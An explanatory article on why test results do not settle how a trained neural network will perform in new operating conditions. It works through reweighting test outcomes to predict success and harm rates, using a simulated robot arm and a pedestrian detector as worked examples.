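# Predicting how a trained neural network will perform in conditions it was not tested in

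## Why test results do not settle how a neural network will perform in use

A neural network is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from numbers set by a training procedure rather than from rules written by a programmer. To process an image, the program multiplies the pixel values by these numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum, and repeats the operation through many layers until it produces an output such as "pedestrian, left of centre". Training adjusts the millions or billions of weights a network can have until the outputs agree as closely as possible with examples that people have labelled. Engineers now build such networks into cars, aircraft and medical equipment, where a wrong output can injure someone, so they want to know beforehand how often the network will fail. They usually test it on examples with known answers, but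 those examples rarely match the conditions in which the network will run.

Developers of a pedestrian detector for a self-driving car might train it, freeze its weights, test it on a few thousand labelled photographs of streets in Palo Alto, California, and then put it in cars in Seattle. The pair of cities comes from *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (O'Brien, Goble and colleagues, 2019). The photographs held back for testing are the test set, and the mix of situations they came from makes up the test conditions. The operating conditions are the mix of situations the detector meets in Seattle. Engineers describe a situation by its context features, such as brightness, weather or type of road. They often score a detector by its recall, the share of pedestrians present that it detects. A recall of 98% in Palo Alto means that the detector missed two of every hundred pedestrians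 in the test set.

Makers of automated driving systems also state an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they designed the system to work, such as city streets by day or night, dry or wet, at up to 40 miles per hour. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) points out that guarantees of safety lapse when the system leaves that domain. But an operational design domain can include wet streets without specifying how often the streets are wet. That information belongs in an operational profile, a probability distribution over the situations that occur in use. Palo Alto and Seattle can both fall within the same design domain and have quite different profiles.

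### What verification of ordinary software relies on

To decide whether to trust conventional software, safety engineers do more than test it on a sample of inputs. They write down what the program must do, then trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and each line back to a requirement. Reviewers read the code, and testers check that their tests exercise every requirement and every branch of the code. The aviation software standard DO-178C requires steps like these, and *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) examines which of its requirements a neural network could meet.

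The developer of a pedestrian detector can write a requirement such as "recall of at least 99% in daylight" and test for it. But no one can write a specification of which arrangements of pixels count as a pedestrian, against which a reviewer could check the program. For a learned component, the training examples take the place of that specification, according to *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by a committee of the US National Academies. Since no one can collect an example of every possible input, the specification always has gaps. Engineers have to assume that an input between two training examples will get an answer between theirs, and the committee warns that this assumption does not hold for some learning algorithms.

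Tracing and code inspection fail for a related reason. In an ordinary braking program, a reviewer can point to the line that applies the brakes when the gap ahead falls below a threshold. A detector's weight file is a very long list of decimals, and no single entry handles pedestrians with umbrellas. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to match weight values to functions, and conclude that a network cannot meet the standard's tracing objectives. Reviewers also cannot find situations that the training data missed by reading the weights.

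Tests can achieve full code coverage of a neural network, meaning that they run all of its code, and still miss conditions that affect its performance. If an ordinary program contains the instruction "if it is raining, slow down", a tester who has tried only dry weather will find that the slowing-down branch never ran, and will know that a test is missing. A neural network has hardly any branches. It runs the same multiplications and additions on every image and keeps its behaviour in the weights, so, as Dmitriev and colleagues note, one randomly chosen input can be enough for 100% code coverage. That input could be a photograph of a sunny street, which would not show how the network performs in rain. Counting neurons instead of lines of code does not help, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne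 Machine Learning Certification*.

Dmitriev and colleagues find a way to certify low-criticality aircraft software that uses a neural network. It works because the standard does not apply the objectives that are hard for neural networks to meet at that level, so it offers little help with more safety-critical systems such as pedestrian detectors.

### What explanations and proofs can replace

Explanation methods may help show what a network's weights do, even if nobody can read the weights directly. These methods typically mark the regions of an image that contributed most to an output. This helps engineers find shortcuts, which are accidental patterns in the training data that a network has come to depend on. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. An engineer who found that the pedestrian detector responded mainly to the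 stripes of a crosswalk could add photographs of people crossing elsewhere and retrain it. The committee calls such tools "data debuggers" and adds that they take a lot of labour.

Explanations of a network's decisions are a poor substitute for reading code, though. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) cautions that even explanations drawn from inside a network are not guaranteed to reflect the operation that produced the decision. Some methods do come with a proof that the features they pick out are enough to determine the network's output. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes how much computation these explanations take for large networks, because each one requires solving NP-complete problems, for which known general methods can slow down enormously as the problem grows. To reduce the computation, the paper proposes starting with a much smaller stand-in for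 the network and enlarging it step by step. Even if this works perfectly, the engineer has a correct account of why the detector fired on one photograph but still doesn't know how often it will miss people in Seattle.

Formal proof looks more promising than testing, since a proof covers infinitely many inputs at once. A typical proof shows that the network gives the same answer for a photograph and for every version of it in which no pixel changes by more than a tiny amount. For these images, a proof is better than any number of tests. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between programs that attempt such proofs. The winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either with a proof or with a counterexample.

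The contest's problems are small, however. For one set, Konstantin Kaulen trained networks specifically to make proofs easier. One of them classified 83.5% of small test photographs correctly, and the winning program could prove that the answer would stay correct for 66% if each pixel changed by up to two steps on a scale of 255. For a network trained to withstand changes of eight steps, the figures were 57% and 35%. The contest's object detector is a cut-down model that takes images of 52 by 52 pixels. Another set of problems concerns a camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre.

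Network size may turn out to be a temporary obstacle to such proofs. A program that two researchers built in two months with an AI coding assistant took second place in the contest. Stating what to prove is the deeper difficulty. The National Academies point out that changes such as a turn in the weather often do not correspond to any simple set of pixel changes. There is therefore no simple set of images for "Seattle in November" over which to prove anything. One workaround is to generate the altered images with a second network and prove the property for every image it can generate. The contest includes a set of problems of this kind, in which the generator slants handwritten digits sideways. Such a proof applies to real conditions only to the extent that the generator reproduces the change accurately.

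Proofs are most useful when the input is a few physical quantities. The same competition uses a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs that describe the state of the aircraft. A proof about such a network can cover a whole range of situations and replace testing across that range. A camera image has thousands or millions of inputs, and the National Academies conclude that verification for images has to rely on testing instead.

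### How much a clean test record supports

Developers therefore have to rely mostly on testing, and they can calculate how strong the evidence from it is. Suppose the detector fails in a fraction p of all situations in the test conditions, and the developers test it on n situations drawn independently from those conditions. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. If they see none, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance is 5%, because at any higher rate the chance of a clean record would be below 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, since ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

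So 3,000 tests without a failure support the claim that the detector fails in at most 1 situation in 1,000, but no stronger claim. One failure among the 3,000 raises the bound to about 1 in 630. The National Academies say existing practice achieves failure rates below one in a billion for critical subsystems, while an error rate of 5% counts as excellent on a standard image benchmark. If the one in a billion refers to single tests, the formula requires three billion tests without a failure. Estimates of how many miles a self-driving car must drive before anyone can call it safe use the same arithmetic.

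It also matters whether the test cases are independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second collects 3,000 frames in 100 seconds. Those frames amount to one test, or a few, because a detector that finds a pedestrian in one frame will very probably find the same pedestrian in the next.

The number of possible situations can far exceed the number of tests. Ten context features with ten possible values each, such as ten levels of brightness and ten kinds of weather, give ten billion combinations. Testing each combination once, at one test per second, would take more than 300 years. A set of 3,000 tests covers at most about one in every three million combinations.

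3,000 tests can support a claim about ten billion combinations for the same reason that an opinion poll of a few thousand people can describe a large country. The bound of 3/n concerns the average over a population, and a random sample estimates an average well however large the population is. But the bound holds only for the mix of situations that the developers sampled, just as a poll describes only the country where it was conducted.

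A hypothetical case shows how badly a test result can mislead when a detector is used somewhere else. Suppose a detector misses one pedestrian in five when it rains at night, and none otherwise. In Palo Alto, rainy nights make up one situation in 1,000, so the overall failure rate is 1 in 5,000. A run of 3,000 tests will contain about three rainy nights, and there is a 55% chance that the detector passes every test. If it does, the developers can correctly report a failure rate of no more than 1 in 1,000 for Palo Alto. If rainy nights make up one situation in ten in Seattle, the detector will fail there in 1 situation in 50, which is twenty times the reported bound.

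The assumption that fails here is that the data in training, testing and use all come from the same distribution, which Hodge and colleagues call the closed-world assumption. Without it or a substitute, there is no general guarantee of performance in use. *Failing Loudly* (2018), a study of methods for detecting changes in data, notes that a change can in theory damage performance to any degree, but that data change all the time in practice, often without harm. A developer who learns only that Seattle differs from Palo Alto therefore cannot tell whether the difference will harm performance.

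### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is the general name for any difference between the data on which developers tested a network and the data it meets in use. To see what can go wrong, write the failure rate as a sum over situations:

failure rate = Σ p(s) × f(s)

Here p(s) is how often situation s occurs, and f(s) is the share of inputs in that situation on which the network fails. Tests in Palo Alto estimate this sum with Palo Alto's values of p and f. Moving to Seattle can change p, add situations the tests did not cover, or change f.

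The made-up case involved a change in frequency. Such a change raises the error rate more than one might expect, because training tends to achieve a low average error by accepting more mistakes on rare cases, which may then become common. The National Academies give the example of medical imaging systems that developers train on patients of a university hospital and then install in a hospital with a very different mix of patients, such as military veterans or people from rural areas. If the tests included enough of the rare cases to estimate f for each of them, this kind of shift is the easiest of the three to handle, because one can keep the old values of f and put in the new frequencies.

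This correction does not work for new situations. If the Palo Alto photographs include no snow, they give no value of f for snow, which Seattle does get. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to distinguish two easily confused cases. A Chinese sign is outside the design domain of a car built for Europe, and the makers never promised that the car would handle it. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the domain, but the network may still fail on it. An alarm meant to detect new things may miss some of them, because a network represents only the aspects of an image that its training task required and may give a novel object much the same internal representation as a familiar one. Developers can check such an alarm only against novelties they have thought of, and the National Academies state that no one can test before deployment whether those resemble the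 ones the network will meet.

The most awkward case is when conditions become harder but still fit the same description. "Pedestrian, rain, night" can describe photographs from two cities, yet people in one might wear darker coats, or its roads might reflect more light from shop windows. The competition report by Ladner and colleagues includes results for a compact network that Mădălina Eraşcu and Andreea Postovan trained on German road signs. The network classified 96% of German test signs correctly, 88% of Belgian signs and 82% of Chinese ones, even though the researchers had removed every type of sign that the German collection lacked. The error rate more than tripled on the Belgian signs and rose about fivefold on the Chinese ones. Some of the increase may come from a different mix of sign types, since only 23 Belgian and 15 Chinese types remained. O'Brien and colleagues also cite 2018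 work by Recht and others as evidence that performance can change with minimal changes in the distribution of the inputs.

Statisticians distinguish covariate shift from concept shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change in frequency but the right label for any given input stays the same. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. Under concept shift, the relation between features and outcome changes. Which of the two applies can depend on what counts as a feature. If the features are pixels, the move to Seattle is covariate shift, because a person in a dark coat is a person in either city. If the features are descriptions such as "rain, night", the move looks like concept shift, because the same description now goes with more failures. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites evidence that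 concept shift accounts for most of the loss of performance across a wide range of real examples. If the same holds for descriptions of road scenes, correcting only for changes in their frequency will often leave most of the loss in place.

After a model's performance has dropped, one can tell to some extent which kind of change has occurred. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) presents a method that divides a measured drop into three parts very like those above: hard but familiar examples that have become more frequent, a changed relation between features and outcomes, and poor results on examples that were rare or absent in training. It is harder to tell before a drop has been measured, because a change in the features does not by itself identify the mechanism that produced it. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes this point explicitly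 and contrasts a change in the population with a fault in how the data are recorded, which call for different repairs. For example, video from Seattle may look different because the city is different or because someone fitted the camera badly.

### Predicting performance is a separate task from improving it

Much of the research on distribution shift has tried to build networks that are less affected by it. O'Brien and colleagues review three kinds of technique. Domain adaptation adjusts a trained network to a new setting. RoyChowdhury and colleagues took a pedestrian detector trained on sunny images and trained it further on unlabelled images taken in rain, in snow, under overcast skies and at night. The adapted detector found more pedestrians than the original. Style transfer redraws an unfamiliar image to look like a familiar one. For example, it might make a night scene look like day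 before the detector processes it. Few-shot learning aims to teach a network a new task from very few labelled examples. One robot system could learn a new task from a single real-world demonstration.

All of this may well make the detector better in Seattle, but it doesn't give the developers an estimate of its accuracy there, which is the objection that O'Brien and colleagues raise. Domain adaptation even makes the Palo Alto test results less useful, because tuning changes the weights and those results describe the network before tuning. Forecasting a failure also does nothing to prevent it. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021) reported progress on forecasting drops in accuracy but called the problem of reducing them completely open.

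The National Academies found in 2025 that learned components still fell short of safety-critical standards, because the statistics behind them give rare events too little weight and nobody can guarantee equally good results in every condition of use. The committee wants developers to redesign these components so that they keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their domain. This requires better training, but also a way to establish how accurate a component will be in conditions where no one has tested it. O'Brien and colleagues worked only on the second problem. They left the network unchanged and tried to calculate its ML Dependability, the probability that it completes its task without harm in stated operating conditions.

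## A simulated robot arm: predicting success and harm by reweighting test results

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to predict how many failures a network would have in new conditions, and of what kinds. They sort every run into one of three outcomes. In a success, the network completes its task without causing harm. In a task failure, it neither completes the task nor causes harm, as when a delivery robot stops halfway down the street. A harmful failure is any run in which the network causes harm, even if it completes the task, as when the robot knocks someone over but still reaches the right door.

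ML Dependability is the probability of the first outcome. Task Undependability is the probability of a task failure, and Harmful Undependability is the probability of a harmful failure. Every run ends in exactly one of these three outcomes, so the probabilities add up to 1. A success rate alone doesn't distinguish a robot that fails by standing still from one that fails by hitting people. Rules for deploying robots can draw the same distinction. For example, *ROBOGATE* (2026), a procedure for testing robot arms before use, allows an arm to drop up to 3% of objects but allows no collisions.

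### From test results to a prediction

Suppose developers test a pedestrian detector in 1,000 situations, 900 by day and 100 by night. It fails in 9 of the day situations and 10 of the night ones, so its success rate is 99% by day, 90% by night and 98.1% overall. The cars that use it will do half their driving at night. If the detector keeps the same success rates by day and by night, its success rate in use will be

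0.5 × 99% + 0.5 × 90% = 94.5%

The failure rate almost triples, from 1.9% to 5.5%, although the detector is no worse than before in either kind of light. The developers can predict this without photographs from the new city, as long as they know how much of the driving there happens at night.

The general method works the same way. The developers divide the space of possible situations into regions, so that every situation belongs to exactly one region. For each region d they count the tests that fell in it, n_d, and the successes among them, k_d. From weather records or other statistics they work out w_d, the probability that a situation in use falls in that region. Then they add up:

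ML Dependability ≈ Σ w_d × k_d / n_d

Counting task failures or harmful failures instead of successes gives the other two measures. The three shares add up to 1 within each region and the weights add up to 1 across regions, so the three predictions also add up to 1.

If there were only a few possible situations, and each always led to the same outcome, the developers could run each one once and the sum would be exact. O'Brien and colleagues use regions because most real quantities, such as speed, can take infinitely many values. Statisticians call the technique importance weighting. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) traces the assumption behind it, covariate shift, to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. O'Brien's group used the weights to assess a finished model, while much of that literature uses them to train better models.

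### The experiment

The simulated robot in the experiment moves along a line between 0 and 50 inches from its base. A neural network moves it 5 inches forward or back every second for 100 seconds. An obstacle crosses its path from right to left, with its near edge 25 inches from the base. To succeed, the robot must reach or pass a goal position and avoid the obstacle for the whole run. A collision ends the run and counts as a harmful failure.

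Three numbers describe each run: the speed of the obstacle (0 to 10 inches per second), the time at which it starts to move (0 to 10 seconds) and the position of the goal (0 to 50 inches). The network is tiny, with two layers of weights. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts the weights to collect more reward. They gave 30 points for reaching the goal and took away 50 for a collision, because they wanted to put safety first. Each second the network received the obstacle's speed and the positions of the robot, the obstacle and the goal, with some random noise to imitate imperfect sensors, but it did not receive the time.

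The researchers then froze the network and tested it in 100,000 runs, with all three numbers drawn uniformly from their ranges. It succeeded in 90.35% of the runs, while 4.18% were task failures and 5.47% were harmful failures. All the task failures involved obstacles moving at 0.80 inches per second or less. The network had learned to hold the robot back until the obstacle had passed, and very slow obstacles left too little time to reach the goal afterwards. All the harmful failures involved goals at 38.47 inches or beyond.

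To make predictions, the researchers divided each of the three ranges into ten equal parts, which gave 1,000 regions with about 100 tests in each. They then chose four new sets of operating conditions, some aimed at the places where the network had failed. The start time stayed uniform in all four.

| Conditions | Obstacle speed (inches per second) | Goal (inches) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | uniform, 0 to 10 | uniform, 0 to 50 |
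| Operating 1 | uniform, 0 to 10 | uniform, 0 to 30 |
| Operating 2 | uniform, 0 to 10 | uniform, 30 to 50 |
| Operating 3 | bell curve, mean 3, standard deviation 2 | uniform, 30 to 50 |
| Operating 4 | bell curve, mean 3, standard deviation 2 | bell curve, mean 35, standard deviation 10 |

A bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) has no limits, so some draws fell outside the allowed range. The researchers moved those to the nearest edge, so a speed drawn as −1, for example, became 0.

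For each set of conditions, they used the old tests to predict the three measures, then ran 100,000 new simulations to check the predictions. All twelve predictions came within 2 percentage points of the observed figures.

One of these predictions is easy to check by hand, although the paper does not do so. All the harm in testing occurred at goals of 38.47 inches or more. Operating conditions 2 cover only goals from 30 to 50 inches, which made up 40% of the tests and included all the harmful ones. The predicted harm is therefore 5.47% / 0.4, or about 13.7%. Given the reported accuracy, the observed figure must lie between 11.7% and 15.7%.

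The same arithmetic shows that conditions 1 and 2 barely test the method. The boundary at 30 inches is also a boundary between regions, and the runs inside every region are spread evenly in both testing and use. Reweighting therefore only discards the tests with goals that don't occur in the condition and counts the rest. The new simulations are in effect a second sample from the same population, so the two samples would agree closely for any network. Only the bell curves in conditions 3 and 4 could show whether the method works when the mix inside a region changes.

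### How uncertain a reweighted estimate is

O'Brien and colleagues left confidence intervals to future work, but the standard formula is short. If the tests are independent and the weights are known exactly, then

variance ≈ Σ w_d² × s_d (1 − s_d) / n_d

where s_d is the success rate in region d. The term s_d (1 − s_d) is the variance of a single pass-or-fail test. Averaging n_d tests divides it by n_d, and multiplying the average by a weight multiplies its variance by the square of the weight.

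In the day-and-night example, the day contributes 0.25 × 0.0099 / 900, or about 0.000003, to the variance, and the night contributes 0.25 × 0.09 / 100, or 0.000225. Almost 99% of the variance therefore comes from the 100 night tests. The standard error, which is the square root of the total, is 1.5 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from about 91.5% to 97.5%. For the original test conditions, the standard error was only 0.4 points. A region that is rare in testing and common in use contributes most of the variance because its term has a large weight in the numerator and a small count in the denominator.

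One way to express the loss is an effective sample size, a term that *Extreme Dimension Reduction for Handling Covariate Shift* (2017) also uses. It is roughly the number of tests drawn directly from the operating conditions that would have given the same precision. It equals the actual number of tests divided by Σ w_d² / q_d, where q_d is the share of tests that fell in region d. The detector's 1,000 tests have an effective sample size of about 360.

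Reweighting can be well worth the added uncertainty. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) estimates the share of water birds in a new collection of photographs, using another collection with a different mix. The true share was 0.222. The estimate was 0.316 without reweighting and 0.212 with importance weighting. But the 95% interval around the weighted estimate was 0.061 wide, compared with 0.019 for an estimate made with the new collection's own labels.

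Developers who know the operating conditions in advance can get a more precise estimate by choosing their tests accordingly. If they split the 1,000 tests evenly between day and night, the standard error falls from 1.5 to 0.7 points. The best split gives each region a number of tests proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its outcomes, here about 250 tests by day and 750 by night. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) proves how much such planning improves on purely random testing.

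The variance formula breaks down when there are no failures, because it then gives a variance of zero. Bishop and Povyakalo (2017), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, take up the problem of bounding a failure rate when the test profile differs from the operating one. A simple bound follows from the 3/n rule for clean test records. If region d has failure rate f_d, the chance of seeing no failures anywhere is at most e to the power −Σ n_d f_d. For that chance to stay above 5%, Σ n_d f_d can be at most about 3. The worst case for the user is that all the failures this allows sit in the region with the largest ratio of weight to tests, so the 95% bound is

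failure rate in use ≤ 3 × (largest w_d / n_d)

When the two profiles match, this is 3/n. If the detector had passed all 1,000 tests, the developers could claim a failure rate of at most 0.3% in the test conditions, but the limit in use would be 1.5%, because the 100 night tests would carry half the weight.

### Why the bell curves gave larger errors

The predictions for the robot were worse under the bell curves than under the uniform conditions, and a shortage of tests does not explain the difference. By the formula above, the 100,000 tests are equivalent to 40,000 tests run under conditions 2, about 26,000 under conditions 3 and about 42,000 under conditions 4. The standard error is at most a third of a percentage point. Even with the sampling error of the new simulations added, chance should rarely produce a gap of more than 0.7 points.

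The likely cause is how the runs are distributed within each region. The method uses a region's average success rate in the tests, which were spread evenly across the region. Under a bell curve, the runs bunch on one side, and moving out-of-range draws to the edge makes the bunching much worse. Under conditions 3 and 4, 6.7% of all runs have an obstacle speed of exactly zero.

For example, the slowest regions, with speeds from 0 to 1, hold 15.9% of the runs under the bell curve. Task failures occur at speeds of 0.80 or less, which made up 80% of the runs in these regions in testing but make up about 86% under the bell curve. If every run this slow ends in a task failure when the goal is beyond 30 inches, which is roughly consistent with the test results, the method predicts a failure rate of 15.9% × 0.80, or 12.7%, for conditions 3. The true rate is 13.6%, so the prediction is too low by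 nearly 1 percentage point. In conditions 4 the goals also pile up, with 6.7% of them at exactly 50 inches. If collisions are more common there than at 46 inches, the prediction for harm will also be too low.

O'Brien and colleagues recommend finer regions, which would help. If the slowest region ran only from 0 to 0.1, nearly every test in it would fail and the bunching would no longer matter. But cutting each range into 100 parts instead of 10 would create a million regions, and 100,000 tests would leave at least 90% of them empty. An engineer who can't run more tests could count a whole region as failing if any test in it failed. For conditions 3, this would raise the predicted task failures from the slowest regions to as much as 15.9%, which is too high but safer than an underestimate.

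### Assumptions that a simulator makes easy to meet

The method also needs at least one test in every region. The simulated robot arm easily met this requirement, with about 100 tests per region. A single test is enough to meet it but gives a poor estimate, since the region's success rate can then only be 0% or 100%. With more dimensions, the number of regions soon exceeds any feasible number of tests. In later work, collected in O'Brien's 2022 dissertation, O'Brien and colleagues assume the worst possible outcome wherever there are no tests. This keeps the prediction cautious but can make it useless if much of the weight falls on untested regions. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends reviewing both the evidence and the scope of operation when a situation occurs in use that no test covered.

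The list of variables must also be complete. In the simulator, the three numbers and the sensor noise determine the outcome. The noise can be left off the list only while its distribution stays the same, because a worse sensor would change the success rate in every region without changing any of the three numbers. Outside a simulator, it is hard to know what belongs on the list. *Predictive Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes a real robot arm whose control network was trained on more than 3,000 demonstrations. Its success rate fell from about 65% to about 10% when the height of the table changed by a few centimetres, and stayed much the same when a person stood close to the table. An engineer who had recorded the presence of people but not the height of the table would have predicted no change in either case. No short list of variables can capture the many pixels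 of a camera image, so choosing the context features for images is itself a research problem.

Reweighting can even predict worse than assuming no change when the success rates inside the regions change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* tests reweighting on a model that predicts which customers of a music service will cancel. When only the mix of customers changed, reweighting predicted the model's score to within 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, while assuming no change gave an error of 0.12. The researchers then simulated a database fault that recorded no activity for half the customers. This time reweighting was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. In the original data, customers with no recorded activity had stopped listening and were likely to cancel. In the faulty data, many customers with no recorded activity were still active, but reweighting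 treated them as if they had stopped listening. A broken speed sensor that always reads zero would cause the same mistake for the robot, because the weights would shift towards tests with stationary obstacles.

The last requirement is knowledge of the testing and operating distributions. The final sum uses only the operating distribution, but the testing distribution matters because it determines how tests are spread within each region. In the experiment, the researchers chose the operating distributions themselves, so they knew them exactly. For a car in Seattle, they suggest estimating the weights from sources such as weather statistics. It is easy to overlook that separate statistics for each condition don't show how often the conditions occur together. Suppose public records show that 40% of driving happens in the dark and 20% in rain. Multiplying the two gives 8% for rain in the dark,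 but that is correct only if rain is equally likely by day and by night. Any figure from 0% to 20% is consistent with the records.

Such an error matters more when success rates differ more between regions. For the detector with success rates of 99% and 90%, overestimating the share of night driving by 10 percentage points changes the prediction by 0.9 points. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with two language models and two sets of questions. Changing the assumed mix of questions considerably altered the estimated reliability of OpenAI's 4-o, because its accuracy on the two sets differed widely. The estimate for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 stayed fairly stable.

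Some newer methods include the uncertainty about the weights in their results. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) does this by using a range of operational profiles instead of a single one. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) assigns an uncertainty to the frequency of each situation and to the failure rate within it, and updates both as field data arrive. Related models that divide a vehicle's operating conditions into cells serve as evidence in safety arguments.

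### Reducing harm with a Safety Function

O'Brien and colleagues also learned from the tests how to make the robot safer without retraining the network. When safety engineers cannot make a process safe enough by itself, they often add an external device. A chemical plant, for example, has a pressure relief valve that opens when the pressure gets too high. The researchers call the equivalent for a neural network a Safety Function.

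All the collisions had occurred at goals of 38.47 inches or more, so their single rule replaces any goal beyond 37.97 inches with 37.97 before the network receives it. The half-inch difference is a safety margin. The definition of success did not change, so the robot still had to reach the original goal.

In 100,000 new runs under the testing conditions, the rule cut harmful failures from 5.47% to 0.007%, or from thousands of collisions to seven. The success rate rose by about 4.8 percentage points, from 90.35% to 95.19%. Task failures, such as stopping short of a distant goal, rose only slightly, from 4.18% to 4.81%.

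With nearer goals, the network held the robot back until the obstacle had passed, then moved it as far forward as it could, often beyond the goal. With distant goals, it got the timing wrong and drove the robot into the obstacle, even though it had enough time to wait in most of these runs. So when the rule supplied a nearer goal, the network waited, and the robot then overshot that goal and reached the real one.

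The researchers do not expect Safety Functions to raise the success rate in general. This one did because the task allowed overshooting. If the robot had needed to stop at its goal, for instance to put something down, the rule could have caused a task failure in every run with a goal beyond 37.97 inches, which is 24% of all runs.

The seven remaining collisions happened where the goal and the obstacle speed were at their upper limits. The researchers did not report the rule's effect in the four new operating conditions, but reweighting gives an idea of how much the conditions would matter. If all seven collisions lay in the regions with speeds above 9 and goals beyond 45 inches, which hold 1% of the tests, or about 1,000 runs, the harm rate there is about 0.7%. In a workplace where every run fell in these regions, harm would be 100 times as frequent as it was across all the tests.

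### What an error of two points means for safety

An error of 2 percentage points is good accuracy for a success rate of around 90%. For the 13.7% harm rate predicted in conditions 2, it is a relative error of about 15%, and an engineer could still conclude that the robot is far too dangerous. But with the Safety Function in place, the harm rate is 0.007%, and an error of 2 points is almost 300 times as large. If a factory will accept only one collision in 10,000 runs, a prediction of zero harm with an error of 1 run in 50 is too imprecise to show whether the robot meets that limit.

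The 2 points describe the worst of twelve comparisons, but some predictions support much stronger claims. In conditions 1, where goals stay below 30 inches, the predicted harm is zero. About 60,000 tests fell in that range without a collision, and the mix inside each region is the same in testing and use. The 3/n bound therefore applies, so harm in those conditions is at most 1 in 20,000 with 95% confidence. No such bound applies to the bell curves, because the error there comes from the changed mix inside the regions. More tests with the same regions would not reduce that error.

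Showing that a harm rate is below one in a million takes three million runs without harm, under the conditions the rate applies to. That is feasible for a simulation as simple as this one. With physical robots, Majumdar and colleagues could run just over 500 trials to check their predictions for twelve changed conditions. They made those predictions with a different method, editing photographs of the workspace to show each change and measuring how unusual the edited images were for the control network. On average, the predicted success rate was off by 10 percentage points for one network and 19 for the other.

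## Pedestrian detection: choosing which conditions matter

Unlike the simulated robot arm, a street photograph doesn't come with a list of variables. O'Brien, Medoff and colleagues (2021) looked for a few describable features that would let the same reweighting work on camera images, and tried them on a pedestrian detector in *Network Generalization Prediction for Safety Critical Tasks in Novel Operating Domains*.

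They named the task Network Generalization Prediction. Developers have a fixed network and labelled test images from one domain, and want to predict how the network will perform in another domain where they have no labelled images. As with the robot arm, they need to know how often each situation occurs in the new domain.

### Why adding features can make a prediction worse

Each combination of feature values is a context. If each of J features has m possible values, there are m^J contexts, so the number of test images needed to cover every context even once grows exponentially with the number of features.

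O'Brien and colleagues used 10,000 test images from Berkeley Deep Drive, a collection of dashcam recordings from across the United States. They recorded nine features for each pedestrian: the time of day, the weather, the type of scene (city street, residential or highway), the brightness of the image and of the box around the pedestrian, whether the pedestrian was in the road, and three counts of the people in the image (in the road, outside it, and in total). Dividing each brightness and count into ten levels gives 10.8 million contexts. The test images contain 11,653 pedestrians, so more than 99.8% of those contexts would have no pedestrians in them.

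Using fewer features leaves more data in each context, but omitting one that matters can make the prediction as wrong as a plain average. The researchers therefore wanted the smallest set of features that still explains most of the misses, which they call the context subspace.

### Ranking features by what they reveal about misses

They scored each feature by its mutual information with the detector's errors, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose a detector produces these results on 1,000 pedestrians:

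| | Detected | Missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Night | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

If light made no difference, the detector would miss 30% of pedestrians by day and by night, which is 150 of the 500 at night. It actually missed 250. Mutual information combines the discrepancies in all four cells:

I = Σ p(light, outcome) × log₂ [p(light, outcome) / (p(light) × p(outcome))]

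The cell for night-time misses contributes 0.25 × log₂(0.25 / 0.15), or 0.184. The four cells add up to 0.147 bits. The outcome by itself has 0.881 bits of uncertainty, so knowing the lighting removes about a sixth of it. A feature unrelated to the misses would score zero.

Picking the highest scores would often mean picking the same information twice. If the street lamps are lit exactly when it is night, "lamps lit" also scores 0.147 bits, but adds nothing once light is on the list. O'Brien and colleagues therefore subtract the overlap with every feature already chosen:

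score = I(feature, misses) − Σ I(feature, chosen feature)

"Lamps lit" shares a full bit of information with light, so its score drops to −0.853. A feature with only 0.05 bits about the misses but no overlap with light would score much higher. The algorithm picks the best feature, recalculates the scores of the rest, and repeats. On the Berkeley images it chose image brightness first, then whether the pedestrian was in the road, then the type of scene. Time of day came fifth, probably because brightness already conveys most of it. Weather was not among the first six.

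The score is an approximation, because calculating exactly how much information several features give together quickly becomes too large a task. A feature that matters only in combination with others can get a low score. For example, suppose a detector misses people in pale clothes by day and people in dark clothes at night. If both cases are equally common, clothing colour alone doesn't help predict the misses and scores zero, although clothing colour and light together would predict them well.

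A more serious weakness for predicting performance elsewhere is that mutual information depends on how often each condition occurred in the tests. If the same detector still misses 10% of pedestrians by day and 50% at night, but only 1% of the pedestrians appear at night, the mutual information falls from 0.147 to 0.007 bits, about a twentieth of its earlier value. Night could therefore drop off the list even when the developers plan to use the detector somewhere with much more night driving.

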